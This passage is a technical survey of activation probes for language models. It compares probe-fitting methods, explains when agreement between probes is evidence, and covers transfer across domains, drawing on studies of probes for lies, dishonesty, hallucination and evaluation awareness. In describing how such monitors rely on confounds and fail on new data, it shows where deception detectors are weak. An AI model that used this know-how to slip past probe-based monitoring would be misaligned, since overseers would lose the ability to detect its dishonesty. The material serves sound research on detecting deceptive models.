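|---|---|---|---|
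| Difference in means (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LDA with penalty (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| LDA (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

This may be why LDA did well on its training domain and poorly elsewhere in *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), which compared eight methods on 18 datasets in Llama-2-13B-chat. Sample size is another plausible explanation, because each probe had 400 training questions, far too few to estimate Σ for activations with thousands of dimensions.

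The best penalty tends to lie between the extremes. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to tell factual from hallucinated text in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets. The difference in means had an average AUROC of 0.834, LDA with shrinkage 0.920, and logistic regression without a penalty 0.928. Logistic regression with a strong penalty (C = 0.001) did best, at 0.952. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, strengthening the penalty from C = 1, the default in many software packages, to C = 0.001 raised the AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957.

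When Lee, Seo and Lim removed the difference in means from the activations, a linear probe fell to 0.499, about chance. The other dimensions may still matter despite this result. In the example, deleting x₁ also leaves a probe at chance, yet x₂ added 0.12 to AUROC when both were available. Lee, Seo and Lim describe the mean shift as necessary but insufficient.

How much the choice of method matters depends on the data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the difference in means with the logistic regression direction in two models. For compassion, the cosines between them were 0.98 and 0.99. For honesty, they were 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more.

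### Methods that need no truth labels

Two methods do without truth labels and look for structure in pairs of examples instead.

The first method takes the difference dᵢ between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences are largest. This direction is their first principal component, the unit vector v that maximises Σᵢ(v·dᵢ)². The method assumes that the property of interest causes more variation within pairs than anything else does. It also leaves the sign of v undetermined, so researchers still need a few labels to know which end means "true". Standard software subtracts the average difference first, which removes the signal if every difference is positive minus negative. Randomly swapping the order within pairs avoids this.

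If each pair in the two-dimensional example consists of one random member of each class, the first principal component of the differences is about (1, 0.74). Its AUROC is 0.67, which is worse than that of the difference in means. The noise runs along the diagonal and pulls the component towards the diagonal, so x₂ gets a weight of the wrong sign. If the members of each pair share the same noise, it cancels and the method returns (1, 0). Well-matched pairs therefore matter more for this method than for any other. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, the "prompt modified" signal accounted for at least 68% of the variation in the differences in every model, so the first component mostly measured whether the prompt had been modified.

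The second method is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, the label-free search by Burns, Ye and colleagues. It trains a linear probe on pairs made of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If p is the probability of truth that the probe assigns, the loss for a pair is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

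CCS assumes that truth is the feature that best fits this pattern. But a probe that detects the word "not" fits it perfectly, since only one statement in each pair contains the word. Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the average activation of each group separately, which removes any constant effect of the wording. Other features remain after this step. For example, whether a claim is widely believed also flips under negation, so the loss cannot distinguish it from truth.

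CCS results vary widely. Marks and Tegmark paired statements about cities with their negations, and in the larger Llama-2 models CCS generalised about as well as the methods that use labels. On Lee, Seo and Lim's hallucination datasets, CCS had an average AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

### Small neural networks and the linear gap

A linear probe can't detect a property that depends on a combination of features. The usual alternative is a small neural network, also called an MLP probe. With one hidden layer its score is

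w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Bhandari and colleagues used three hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units. For Gemma-2-2B that makes about 609,000 parameters, against 2,305 for a linear probe. The assumption is that the examples are numerous and varied enough to pin all of these down. The typical failures are overfitting and, less obviously, computing the property instead of finding it.

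Two 2026 papers disagree about whether networks outperform linear probes. Lee, Seo and Lim found that a network with 256 hidden units came within 0.002 of logistic regression's AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They argue that networks often look better only because the linear probe they are compared with has a poor covariance estimate or too weak a penalty. Bhandari and colleagues largely ruled out that explanation for their data by using hundreds of thousands of examples and testing shrinkage, which changed LDA's AUROC by at most 0.010. Their networks still outperformed LDA, by 0.759 to 0.711 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.687 to 0.610 in Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.732 to 0.632 in Qwen2.5-3B.

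The labels may explain the disagreement. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether the word was right. They balanced the four combinations so that neither the answer nor the appended word alone predicts the label. If the activation holds correctness (1 or 0) in one coordinate and the word (1 for "True", 0 for "False") in another, the positive examples lie at (1, 1) and (0, 0), the negative ones lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both classes average (0.5, 0.5). No linear probe can rank these examples better than chance, but a network easily can. The gap could mean that the network itself compared the word with the answer's correctness, which Bhandari and colleagues list as an open question.

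LDA's AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 is more informative here because a linear probe cannot itself compare the word with the model's answer. The scores suggest that the model had already made this comparison, at least in part.

If a neural network probe outperforms a linear probe, the linear probe missed some information that predicts the label in this data. This doesn't show that the model stores the property in non-linear form, and the extra information may belong to a confound. If the network does no better, a linear boundary is sufficient for these examples, but this doesn't show what the boundary measures. Non-linear signals do exist. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, removed the linear trace of a concept from an image model and found that a quadratic probe could still recover the concept from the covariance of the activations.

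### Attention probes

All the probes so far take a single vector, from one token or an average. An attention probe learns which tokens to use. It has two weight vectors, a query q and a value v, and its score for a text of T tokens is

a₁(v·h₁) + … + a_T(v·h_T), with a_t = e^(q·h_t) / (e^(q·h₁) + … + e^(q·h_T))

The weights a_t add up to 1. In the earlier example, five tokens scored 2 and the other 95 scored 0, so averaging diluted the signal to 0.1. If q·h is 4 for those five tokens and 0 for the others, the five receive 74% of the weight and the score is 1.48.

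An attention probe assumes that a single linear query can identify the informative tokens. The research group EleutherAI relaxed this assumption by using several queries, or heads, and adding a learned weighting towards early or late positions. On a collection of text-classification datasets, probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging, while results with one head were mixed. On a second collection, attention probes weren't clearly better than last-token probes. Since a last-token probe is a special case of an attention probe, the extra flexibility evidently made the best solution harder to find.

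Attention probes can also focus on tokens that reveal the label. On a dataset of short biographies, EleutherAI's probe attended to words related to gender. This focus is visible in the attention weights, which is a good reason to inspect them.

### Training with a handful of positive examples

Safety researchers may have only a few confirmed cases of the behaviours that worry them most, but very many normal cases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether training on more of the normal cases helps. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect spam emails and on Llama-3.3-70B to detect dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positive and negative examples or all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

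With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

The likely reason is that the sampling variance of a difference-in-means direction is proportional to 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Five of each give 0.4, while 5 positives and 1,750 negatives give about 0.2, the same as ten of each. If the classes start out equal in size, adding negatives can therefore at most halve the variance, and it can't make an unrepresentative set of positives representative. When tested on text messages instead of emails, the spam probes trained on few positives and all the negatives gained only 0.012 in AUROC, and they caught slightly fewer spam messages at a false-positive rate of 1%.

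Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model to write more positive examples. Doubling the set this way raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Making the set 10 or 20 times larger made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the style of the generated text. Spam is an easy concept for these models, so the results may be too optimistic for subtler kinds of misbehaviour.

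Simple probes have an advantage when examples are scarce. With 200 examples or fewer, Lee, Seo and Lim got better results from a probe restricted to three directions than from full logistic regression, but full logistic regression did better with 500. A researcher with only a few positive examples also can't set any aside for choosing C or the layer, which favours methods with few settings.

### Which to fit first

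The probes with the fewest ways to go wrong come first. The first two take so little compute that they can be fitted every time.

| Order | Probe | When to fit it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference in means | Always | It has no settings, copes with few examples and doesn't rely on correlations that may change |
| 2 | Logistic regression, with C chosen on validation data | Always, if there are enough examples to validate | It is usually the strongest linear probe, and its lead over the first shows how much correlations contribute |
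| 3 | LDA with shrinkage | When examples far outnumber dimensions | It makes the use of correlations explicit and has an exact formula |
| 4 | Attention probe with several heads | When texts are long and the informative tokens unknown | It finds brief signals that averaging dilutes, and its weights can expose a giveaway |
| 5 | Small neural network | After tuning the linear probes | It reveals whether they miss predictive information |
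| 6 | First principal component of differences, or CCS | When truth labels are missing or doubtful, and well-matched pairs exist | Neither can copy errors in the labels, though both need a check on what they found |

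## When agreement between kinds of probe counts as evidence

Researchers who fit several of these probes to the same activations often find that most of them work. Each additional success is weaker evidence that the signal is real if the probes could all have succeeded for the same wrong reason.

### The argument from independent methods

In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin cited as evidence for atoms that thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, gave roughly the same answer. Each method rested on assumptions that might have been false. But if there were no atoms, thirteen unrelated mistakes would have had to produce roughly the same number by coincidence.

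Philosophers of science call a phenomenon robust if several independent methods detect it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, traces the use of several methods back to Aristotle. Wimsatt opens with a remark by the biologist Richard Levins, "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and with Charles Peirce's advice that reasoning should resemble a cable, which can be strong even if every fibre is slender, and not a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link.

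The argument fails when the methods share a source of error. Early electron micrographs of bacteria seemed to show small pouches of membrane, which biologists named mesosomes. The sample preparation was creating the pouches, so more micrographs of samples prepared the same way could not have exposed the mistake. Biologists found it by varying the preparation.

Even a partly shared error can greatly weaken the evidence from agreement between probes. Suppose a probe has a 90% chance of succeeding if the signal is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. If three probes err independently, three successes are 0.9³/0.2³, or about 91, times as likely with a real signal as without one. If the probes always succeed or fail together, the second and third add nothing, and the ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Now suppose that half of the 20% comes from a confound that every probe can read. Without a real signal, all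 three probes still succeed at least 10% of the time, so the ratio is about 7, and no number of extra probes can raise it above 10.

Psychologists met the same problem in personality testing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observed that researchers typically validate a test by convergence, showing that it agrees with an independent measure of the same trait. They argued that a test also needs discriminant validity, meaning that it must not agree too closely with tests of other traits. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers and teachers as examples of methods. If parents' ratings of their children's sociability match their ratings of the children's diligence better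 than they match teachers' ratings of sociability, the parents are probably reporting a general opinion of each child.

For probes, the traits are properties such as truth or deception, and the methods are the kinds of probe. Klein's restaurant reviews show why the discriminant half matters. Opinions of food and service matched nine times out of ten in the training data, a correlation of 0.8 if praise and criticism are equally common. A perfect probe for praise of the food and a perfect probe for praise of the service would therefore also correlate at 0.8 on those reviews. If two service probes correlate at 0.85, they agree only slightly more than those food and service probes would.

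### What the probes share

Perrin's thirteen methods used different apparatus and physics, but different kinds of probe usually learn from the same examples and labels, and read the same activations at the same layer and token. Most are also linear, so they can respond only to features whose average differs between the classes. If formal wording is more common among the positive examples, difference-in-means, LDA and logistic regression probes can all use it. A small neural network isn't restricted to linear features, but it learns from the same examples, so it can use formal wording too.

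Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They combined the difference in means and logistic regression with several ways of choosing or averaging tokens. All five deception probes had AUROCs between 0.948 and 1.000 on held-out examples of the kind they were trained on, but none exceeded 0.706 on a set of role-play dialogues. Their probes for high-stakes conversations scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data, and all fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations. The five probes' success on familiar data therefore should not be counted as five independent pieces of evidence that they would succeed on other data.

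Agreement between such probes can still rule out some errors caused by the fitting method. If logistic regression succeeds only because of an odd choice of penalty, the difference in means, which has no penalty, should fail. If only a neural network probe succeeds, the probe may be computing the property itself. Agreement doesn't rule out a confound in the examples, because changing the fitting method leaves the confound in place.

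### Equal accuracy, equal scores and equal directions

Researchers use "agreement" for three findings. Two probes may have the same accuracy or AUROC, give similar scores to each example, or have similar directions. Identical directions produce identical scores, and identical scores produce identical AUROCs, but neither implication holds in reverse.

The two-dimensional example from the discussion of LDA shows how little equal accuracy implies. The difference in means scores each activation by x₁ and has a separation of 1.00. Another probe scores it by x₁ − 1.6x₂. The class averages are again 1 apart, and the variance within a class is

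1 + 1.6² − 2 × 1.6 × 0.8 = 1

so this probe has the same separation and the same AUROC of 0.76. Yet the correlation between the two scores within each class is 1 − 1.6 × 0.8 = −0.28. Among true statements, those that one probe ranks high tend to be those that the other ranks low. A researcher who compared only the AUROCs would see perfect agreement.

Comparing scores across the whole test set is better, but it can also overstate how much the probes agree. Suppose two probes each separate the classes by 4 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.998, and their scores are uncorrelated within each class. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, their scores still correlate at 0.80 overall, only because both probes give higher scores to the positives. The correlation within each class shows whether they agree on anything beyond the label.

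Researchers usually compare directions by their ordinary cosine, which weights every dimension equally and so can make similar probes look different. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have a cosine of only 0.20. But if the third coordinate hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.01, their scores correlate at 0.999, because multiplying an almost constant number by 5 barely changes the ranking.

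### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

A better comparison weights the dimensions by how the activations vary. For two probe directions u and v and a covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

u·Σv / (√(u·Σu) × √(v·Σv))

If Σ is the identity matrix, this similarity is the ordinary cosine. If Σ is the within-class covariance, u·Σv is the covariance of the two probes' scores within a class, and u·Σu and v·Σv are their variances. The similarity is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores across examples with the same label.

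It also has a simple connection to accuracy. Let δ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the difference between the class averages, and let w be any probe direction. The separation of w is

w·δ / √(w·Σw)

Now compare w with the LDA direction v = Σ⁻¹δ. Multiplying v by Σ gives back δ, so the top of the similarity formula becomes w·δ. The second square root in the denominator becomes √(δ·Σ⁻¹δ), which is the separation of v itself. The similarity is therefore

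[w·δ / √(w·Σw)] / √(δ·Σ⁻¹δ) = separation of w / separation of v

Since a correlation can't exceed 1, no direction can have a larger separation than v, so v is the best linear probe. This derivation, from *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), requires only the averages and the covariance. The Gaussian assumption is needed only to convert the separation into an AUROC.

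In the two-dimensional example, the difference in means has a separation of 1.00 and the LDA direction has 1.67, so their similarity should be 1.00/1.67 = 0.60. The definition gives the same answer. With u = (1, 0) and v = (1, −0.8), the covariance of the scores is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, their standard deviations are 1 and 0.6, and 0.36/0.6 = 0.60. The ordinary cosine between these directions is 0.78, which overstates their agreement.

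The same result shows when agreement is inevitable. If one probe reaches a fraction a of the best possible separation and another reaches a fraction b, the correlation between their scores within a class must be at least

ab − √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²)

For two probes at 95% of the best separation, this minimum is about 0.8, so they have to agree regardless of whether the labels reflect truth or the presence of a full stop. For two probes at 60%, the minimum is −0.28, as with x₁ and x₁ − 1.6x₂. If the best linear probe has an AUROC of 0.99, two probes at 60% of its separation have AUROCs of about 0.92 and may still rank the examples within each class in partly opposite orders.

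If two linear probes are both close to optimal on the same data, their agreement is not evidence of anything more. It can't help us determine what the labels are a proxy for.

Ying and colleagues mostly use the covariance of both classes together, because the similarity computed this way tracks transfer to new datasets almost linearly (R² = 0.98 in their main test). For classes of equal size, this covariance adds a quarter of the squared difference between the class means along each direction to the within-class variance. The similarity in the two-dimensional example then rises from 0.60 to 0.70. This is the same inflation described above for scores over a whole test set, so a paper that reports the similarity should state which covariance it used.

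The covariance is difficult to estimate. The best separations that Ying and colleagues computed ranged from 22 to 2,725 standard deviations, and real properties are unlikely to be that distinct. They computed the separations on the same half of the data that they used to fit the probes, and their Llama-3.3-70B activations have more dimensions than there were examples, so some direction was bound to separate those examples almost perfectly. It is safer to skip the formula, score held-out examples with both probes, and calculate the correlation between their scores within each class.

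### A study in which the directions agreed

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for a direction that separates reasoning from recall in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per activation. The data were 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions, matched on length. At every layer, Nabi calculated the difference in means and the weights of a logistic regression probe. Both directions reached an AUROC of 1.000 at their best layers, and the cosine between them averaged 0.85 across layers.

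Nabi calls this agreement stronger evidence for a genuinely low-dimensional structure than the accuracy of either direction. Nabi argues that logistic regression could have found any direction that separated the training examples, including one based on quirks of the sample, but the one it found was close to the difference in averages. This argument has some merit, because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. A cosine of 0.85 is therefore not a coincidence, and it suggests that the probe wasn't relying mainly on noise.

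Both directions could reflect the different vocabulary of mathematics problems and trivia questions, so their agreement can't show that the direction concerns reasoning. A classifier given only the words in each prompt, weighted by how distinctive they were, had an AUROC of 0.991. The cosine was also highest, at about 0.99, in the first layer, where the activations are closest to the words. It fell to about 0.73 near layer 15 and then partly recovered. Nabi suggests that both directions picked up surface features in the early layers, and limits the conclusion to these two groups of tasks.

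A logistic regression probe reduces each activation h to the single number w·h + b. Projecting onto w gives the same ranking, so it must give the same AUROC. This weakens another comparison in the study, in which Nabi takes the match between a one-dimensional projection and a "full" 1,024-dimensional probe as evidence that a single direction is enough. A fair test would use a non-linear probe, or a linear probe fitted after removing the first direction.

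Nabi also applied the two methods to a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The best AUROC was still 1.000, but the average cosine between the old and new directions was only about 0.45 for either method. An unchanged AUROC therefore did not mean that the direction had stayed the same.

### A study in which they disagreed

A model sometimes receives contradictory instructions, for example when a developer's system prompt asks for JSON and the user asks for plain English. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, built 41 such conflicts. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict, just before the model began its answer, which instruction it would follow. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each of the two classes, so chance is 0.5.

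At its best layer, the difference in means scored 0.81, logistic regression 0.92 and LDA 0.97. The directions had little in common. Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.02 between the difference in means and LDA, 0.07 between the difference in means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between logistic regression and LDA. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01. Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that the methods recover distinct directions that all separate the classes cleanly.

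This conclusion gives the difference in means too much credit. A classifier given no activations, only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and their order, scored 0.80, because the system prompt wins some conflicts much more often than others. The difference in means scored only 0.01 higher. It did no better by comparison in two other models, scoring 0.74 against the classifier's 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.77 against 0.77 in gpt-oss-20b. The difference in means may therefore have detected little more than the type of conflict. LDA beat the classifier by 16 to 20 points in all three models, so it must have used other information.

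The low cosines also exaggerate the disagreement. LDA can give large weights to directions in which the activations hardly vary, which lowers the ordinary cosine without changing the scores much. The link between similarity and separation gives a rough correction. For Gaussian classes with equal covariances, balanced accuracy is Φ(separation/2), so the three accuracies correspond to separations of about 1.8, 2.8 and 3.8. If LDA were the best linear probe, its scores would correlate within each class at about 0.47 with those of the difference in means and 0.75 with those of logistic regression. This is only an illustration, because the three accuracies come from different layers, but it shows that two probes can have a cosine of 0.02 and still have a fair amount of agreement about individual examples.

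Comparing directions doesn't settle the question in either study. Nabi's directions agree, but both could reflect vocabulary. In the study of instruction conflicts, two of the three probes found information that the description of the conflict doesn't contain, even though the directions disagree.

### When complex probes do no better than simple ones

When a simple probe matches more elaborate ones, that is evidence about the shape of the signal. Lee, Seo and Lim's logistic regression probe detected hallucinated text with an average AUROC of 0.952. They compared it with twelve more complex designs, each of which tested a particular idea, such as tracking how activations change from layer to layer, and none did better. On the same activations, a neural network from earlier work scored 0.919 and a probe that learns how much weight to give each layer scored 0.928. Averaging logistic regression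 probes from the five best layers gave 0.954.

Lee, Seo and Lim attribute these results to the hallucination signal being overwhelmingly a mean shift, in which the activations of factual and hallucinated text form two overlapping clouds, one displaced from the other. The class averages are 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along the displacement, although this direction accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. Scoring by the displacement alone did worse than logistic regression, and LDA with shrinkage closed 73% of that gap. This suggests that most of the gap comes from correlated noise that a good covariance estimate can cancel.

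One of the main pieces of evidence is that removing the mean difference between the two classes reduced a linear probe to chance. This is less specific than it seems, because it would happen with almost any label. Once the classes have the same mean, their averages don't differ along any linear direction. The comparison with non-linear probes is more informative, since a neural network could have used a difference in the shape or spread of the classes, but it did no better than the linear probe.

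The signal the probes agreed on did not generalise. The mean shifts from the three datasets were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.12. In a small trial with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee, Seo and Lim tested the direction learned from supplied answers on 817 answers the model wrote itself. The AUROC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for the best layer on supplied answers, and the mean shifts for the two kinds of answer had a cosine of −0.10.

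They suggest that different types of hallucination have different geometry. Separate confounds in each dataset would produce the same pattern. Answer length isn't one of them, because length alone scored at most 0.610 and correcting for it changed the probes' AUROC by no more than 0.003. But the false answers in a dataset can share many other features, such as recurring phrasing, and a dozen kinds of probe trained on the same answers could all rely on them.

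### Six traits and one shared signal

*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, mentioned earlier, comes close to the design that Campbell and Fiske recommended because it measures six traits. These are awareness of evaluation, confidence in one's own ability, perceived risk, effort, the expertise of the audience, and whether the task is strict or open-ended. Each trait has 200 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in a pair share a question but have different opening sentences. For evaluation awareness, one opening is "Your answer will be scored for correctness" and the other is "A friend is asking you this casually".

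The difference in means failed the discriminant test. The shared "prompt modified" signal described earlier made up 68% to 97% of the variation among the six mean differences, depending on the model. Someone who studied only one trait could easily have mistaken this signal for, say, perceived risk. Agreement at neighbouring layers, or with the first principal component of the differences, would have made the mistake more convincing, because the shared signal would appear there too.

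The paper's interpretation of this signal is uncertain. Both prompts in a pair have an added opening sentence, so it isn't obvious why "modified" should distinguish them. The calculation also used raw differences of unequal length, so one long difference could dominate the result. If six differences were perpendicular to each other but one was ten times as long as the rest, the first component would still account for about 95% of the variation. Establishing a shared signal would require scaling the differences to equal length first, or reporting the cosines between them.

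Low correlations between traits are informative only when measures of the same trait agree with one another. Logistic regression appeared to pass the discriminant test, since its weight vectors for the six traits were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.25 in any model. But probes that have learned nothing also produce perpendicular directions. In the smallest model, no cosine exceeded 0.08, even though the average accuracy over the six traits was only 0.63 and the probe for strict versus open-ended tasks was at chance, with an accuracy of 0.50.

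The paper offers some convergent evidence. In the Qwen models, the probes had an average accuracy of 81% on trivia questions from a new source. However, the new prompts used the same opening sentences, so a probe that detected those sentences would also have scored well. New wording for each trait would have been a harder test.

### Five kinds of probe on learners' essays

Language teachers grade learners on a European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested whether probes could predict a learner's level from the activations of seven text-embedding models. They used 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections, and merged the two highest levels. They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones and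 is 1 for perfect agreement with the human grades and 0 for chance-level agreement.

The researchers chose five kinds of probe because each makes a different assumption about how proficiency is arranged. Linear regression assumes evenly spaced levels along a line, and ordinal regression allows uneven spacing. Logistic regression gives each level its own linear score. The other two are neural networks, one predicting a position on the scale and the other a level. The table shows the probes' results on Qwen3-Embedding-4B at the best layer, first on held-out essays from collections used in training, then on essays from collections left out of it.

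| Probe | Familiar collections | New collections |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.672 | 0.404 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.696 | 0.426 |
| Logistic regression | 0.703 | 0.497 |
| Neural network, position | 0.720 | 0.464 |
| Neural network, level | 0.734 | 0.468 |

Every kind of probe scored lower on new collections of essays than on familiar ones in all seven models. Averaged over the models, the five kinds scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on familiar collections and between 0.43 and 0.45 on new ones, so their agreement on familiar essays did not show that they would do as well on new ones.

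Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan describe this as a collapse, which is a little strong, since none of these averages is near zero. A comparison with simple surface features is more informative, and it shows that most of what the probes added to those features did not carry over to new collections. A model given only the essay's length, average sentence length and average word length scored 0.446 on familiar collections and 0.336 on new ones. Averaged over all layers, probes and models, the activations improved on those scores by 0.141 on familiar collections but by only 0.043 on new ones.

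The collections differ in language, topic, examination and grading procedure, so we can't tell from the experiment which confound was responsible. The scoring may also explain some of the decline, because the collections contain different mixtures of levels. The Italian essays are almost all at levels A1 to B1, while nearly all the essays in one of the English collections are at B1 or above. In the pooled test, a probe could therefore score higher by detecting which collection an essay came from, but this wouldn't help within a single new collection.

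### What stronger corroboration would look like

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they would probably go wrong in different ways. The table lists some possible comparisons and what the methods in each still have in common.

| Comparison | What the probes still share | What agreement makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear probes on the same examples | Examples, labels, linear form | A fault in one fitting method |
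| A linear probe and a neural network on the same examples | Examples and labels | A result that depends on the linear form |
| A supervised probe and a label-free one on the same pairs | The design of the pairs | Fitting mistakes in the labels |
| Probes trained on separately built datasets | The model and the definition of the property | A confound peculiar to one dataset |

A label-free method such as CCS can't fit the labels. If its direction still separates true from false answers, and its scores correlate with a supervised probe's within each class, then mistakes in the labels can't easily explain the result. This holds only if the researcher also chooses the layer and settings without using labels, apart from the few needed to decide which end of the direction means "true", because those choices could otherwise fit the labels too.

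CCS did not provide this kind of support for the hallucination probes, since it barely beat chance on the same data. This failure is weaker evidence than a success would have been, because truth may not be the contrast that best fits the CCS loss. Even a success would not have been conclusive, because CCS learns from the same pairs as the supervised probe, and both can pick up the same confound in those pairs, such as how familiar a statement is.

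For that reason, new data seem more valuable than a new fitting method. A researcher could train one probe on role-play dialogues and another on a separately built set of false denials, then report the within-class correlation between their scores on a third set that resembles neither. If the two training sets have different confounds, a high correlation is hard to explain unless the probes detect something the sets share. That shared property might still be broader than deception, such as a departure from the model's usual answers.

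Campbell and Fiske's discriminant test addresses this last possibility. It requires training probes for rival explanations, such as familiarity, sentiment or instruction-following, in the same way as the truth probes and scoring them on the same examples. Two truth probes of different kinds should then agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a familiarity probe of its own kind. In Nabi's study, one could treat the word-based classifier as the rival and check whether the two directions still agree after controlling for its scores.

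Examples on which probes disagree are also useful. If two probes have the same AUROC but rank some statements very differently, at least one of them is responding to something other than the label, and reading those statements may show what it is. Klein's conflicting reviews were designed to produce such disagreements, and they revealed large differences among probes that had looked interchangeable.

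## Testing a probe on input domains it was not trained on

The direct way to test whether a signal persists across domains is to train a probe on one domain and score it on another. Researchers usually do this for many pairs of domains and collect the scores in a transfer matrix, with training domains in the rows and test domains in the columns. Most of these matrices are for truth probes, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether the scores suggest one truth direction or many.

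### Filling in the matrix

The domains might be statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical elements. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect labelled examples in every domain, and take activations from the same model, layer and token position.
2. Split each domain into a training part and a test part.
3. Train one probe per domain, and score it on the test part of every domain.
4. Train further probes on all the domains except one, and score each on the domain left out.

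The scores on the diagonal show how well a probe can do when the training and test domains match. If the diagonal score in a column is low, low scores elsewhere in that column are only weak evidence of poor transfer between domains.

The split between training and test sets should keep related examples together. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a lie-probe dataset with about 450 statements per model, each of which appears in 6 to 12 transcripts. A random split would put transcripts of the same statement in both sets, so the researchers split by statement. They also scored each probe on up to three kinds of lie absent from its training data.

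Whole domains can also overlap. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes on LLaMA 30B, training each on all topics but one. Accuracy on the held-out topic was 97% for capitals and between 69% and 88% for the other six. They attribute part of the capitals result to the large overlap between the capitals data and the cities data, which was in the training set.

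Accuracy also depends on the threshold, which may not work in a new domain even when the direction does. Suppose true statements score about 1 and false ones about −1 in the training domain, so the threshold is 0. If a new domain raises every score by 3, true statements score about 4 and false ones about 2. The probe then calls everything true and is right half the time, although its AUROC is still 1. Some studies avoid this by subtracting the new domain's average activation before applying the probe. That requires a sample of the new domain with a known balance of true and false statements, which wouldn't be available when the probe is used as a monitor.

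*How well do truth probes generalise?* adjusts for the difficulty of each dataset by dividing a probe's accuracy by that of the best probe trained on the dataset itself. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of its probes recovered more than 80% of the best accuracy. But if the best probe on a two-way question is right 60% of the time, random guessing recovers 83% of the best accuracy. Measuring both accuracies from chance, as (accuracy − 0.5)/(best accuracy − 0.5), would be better. The study's top probe recovered 92.8% on average, but it was selected from 1,440 probes using other examples from the same test datasets. A fair test must exclude the held-out domain from the choice of layer, penalty and fitting method as well as from training.

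### Reading the cells

| Score in a cell | What may explain it | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| High | The probe reads the property, or a confound present in both domains | Change the wording and format of the test domain |
| Near chance | The domains share no linear signal, or the probe relied on something specific to its training domain, or two features cancelled out | Train on both domains and test on a third |
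| Well below chance | The probe relies on a feature that goes with the label in one domain and against it in the other | Find the feature, and train on data where it varies independently of the label |

A score well below chance is more informative than one near chance, because the probe's output still predicts the label well, but with the wrong sign. Poulis and colleagues' probes scored well below chance on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. Averaging over a row hides such cases, because scores of 0.95 and 0.05 average to 0.5, the same as two cells at chance.

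The matrix doesn't have to be symmetric. A probe trained on a domain with many confounds may rely on them and fail elsewhere, while one trained on a cleaner domain works on both domains.

### Six perfect scores and one template

A probe can transfer perfectly between domains without revealing much about deception. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answer questions about 12 facts each from geography, science and history, both honestly and with a lie. A logistic regression probe trained on one subject separated the lies from the honest answers in the other two, with an AUROC of 1.000 for all six pairs of training and test subjects.

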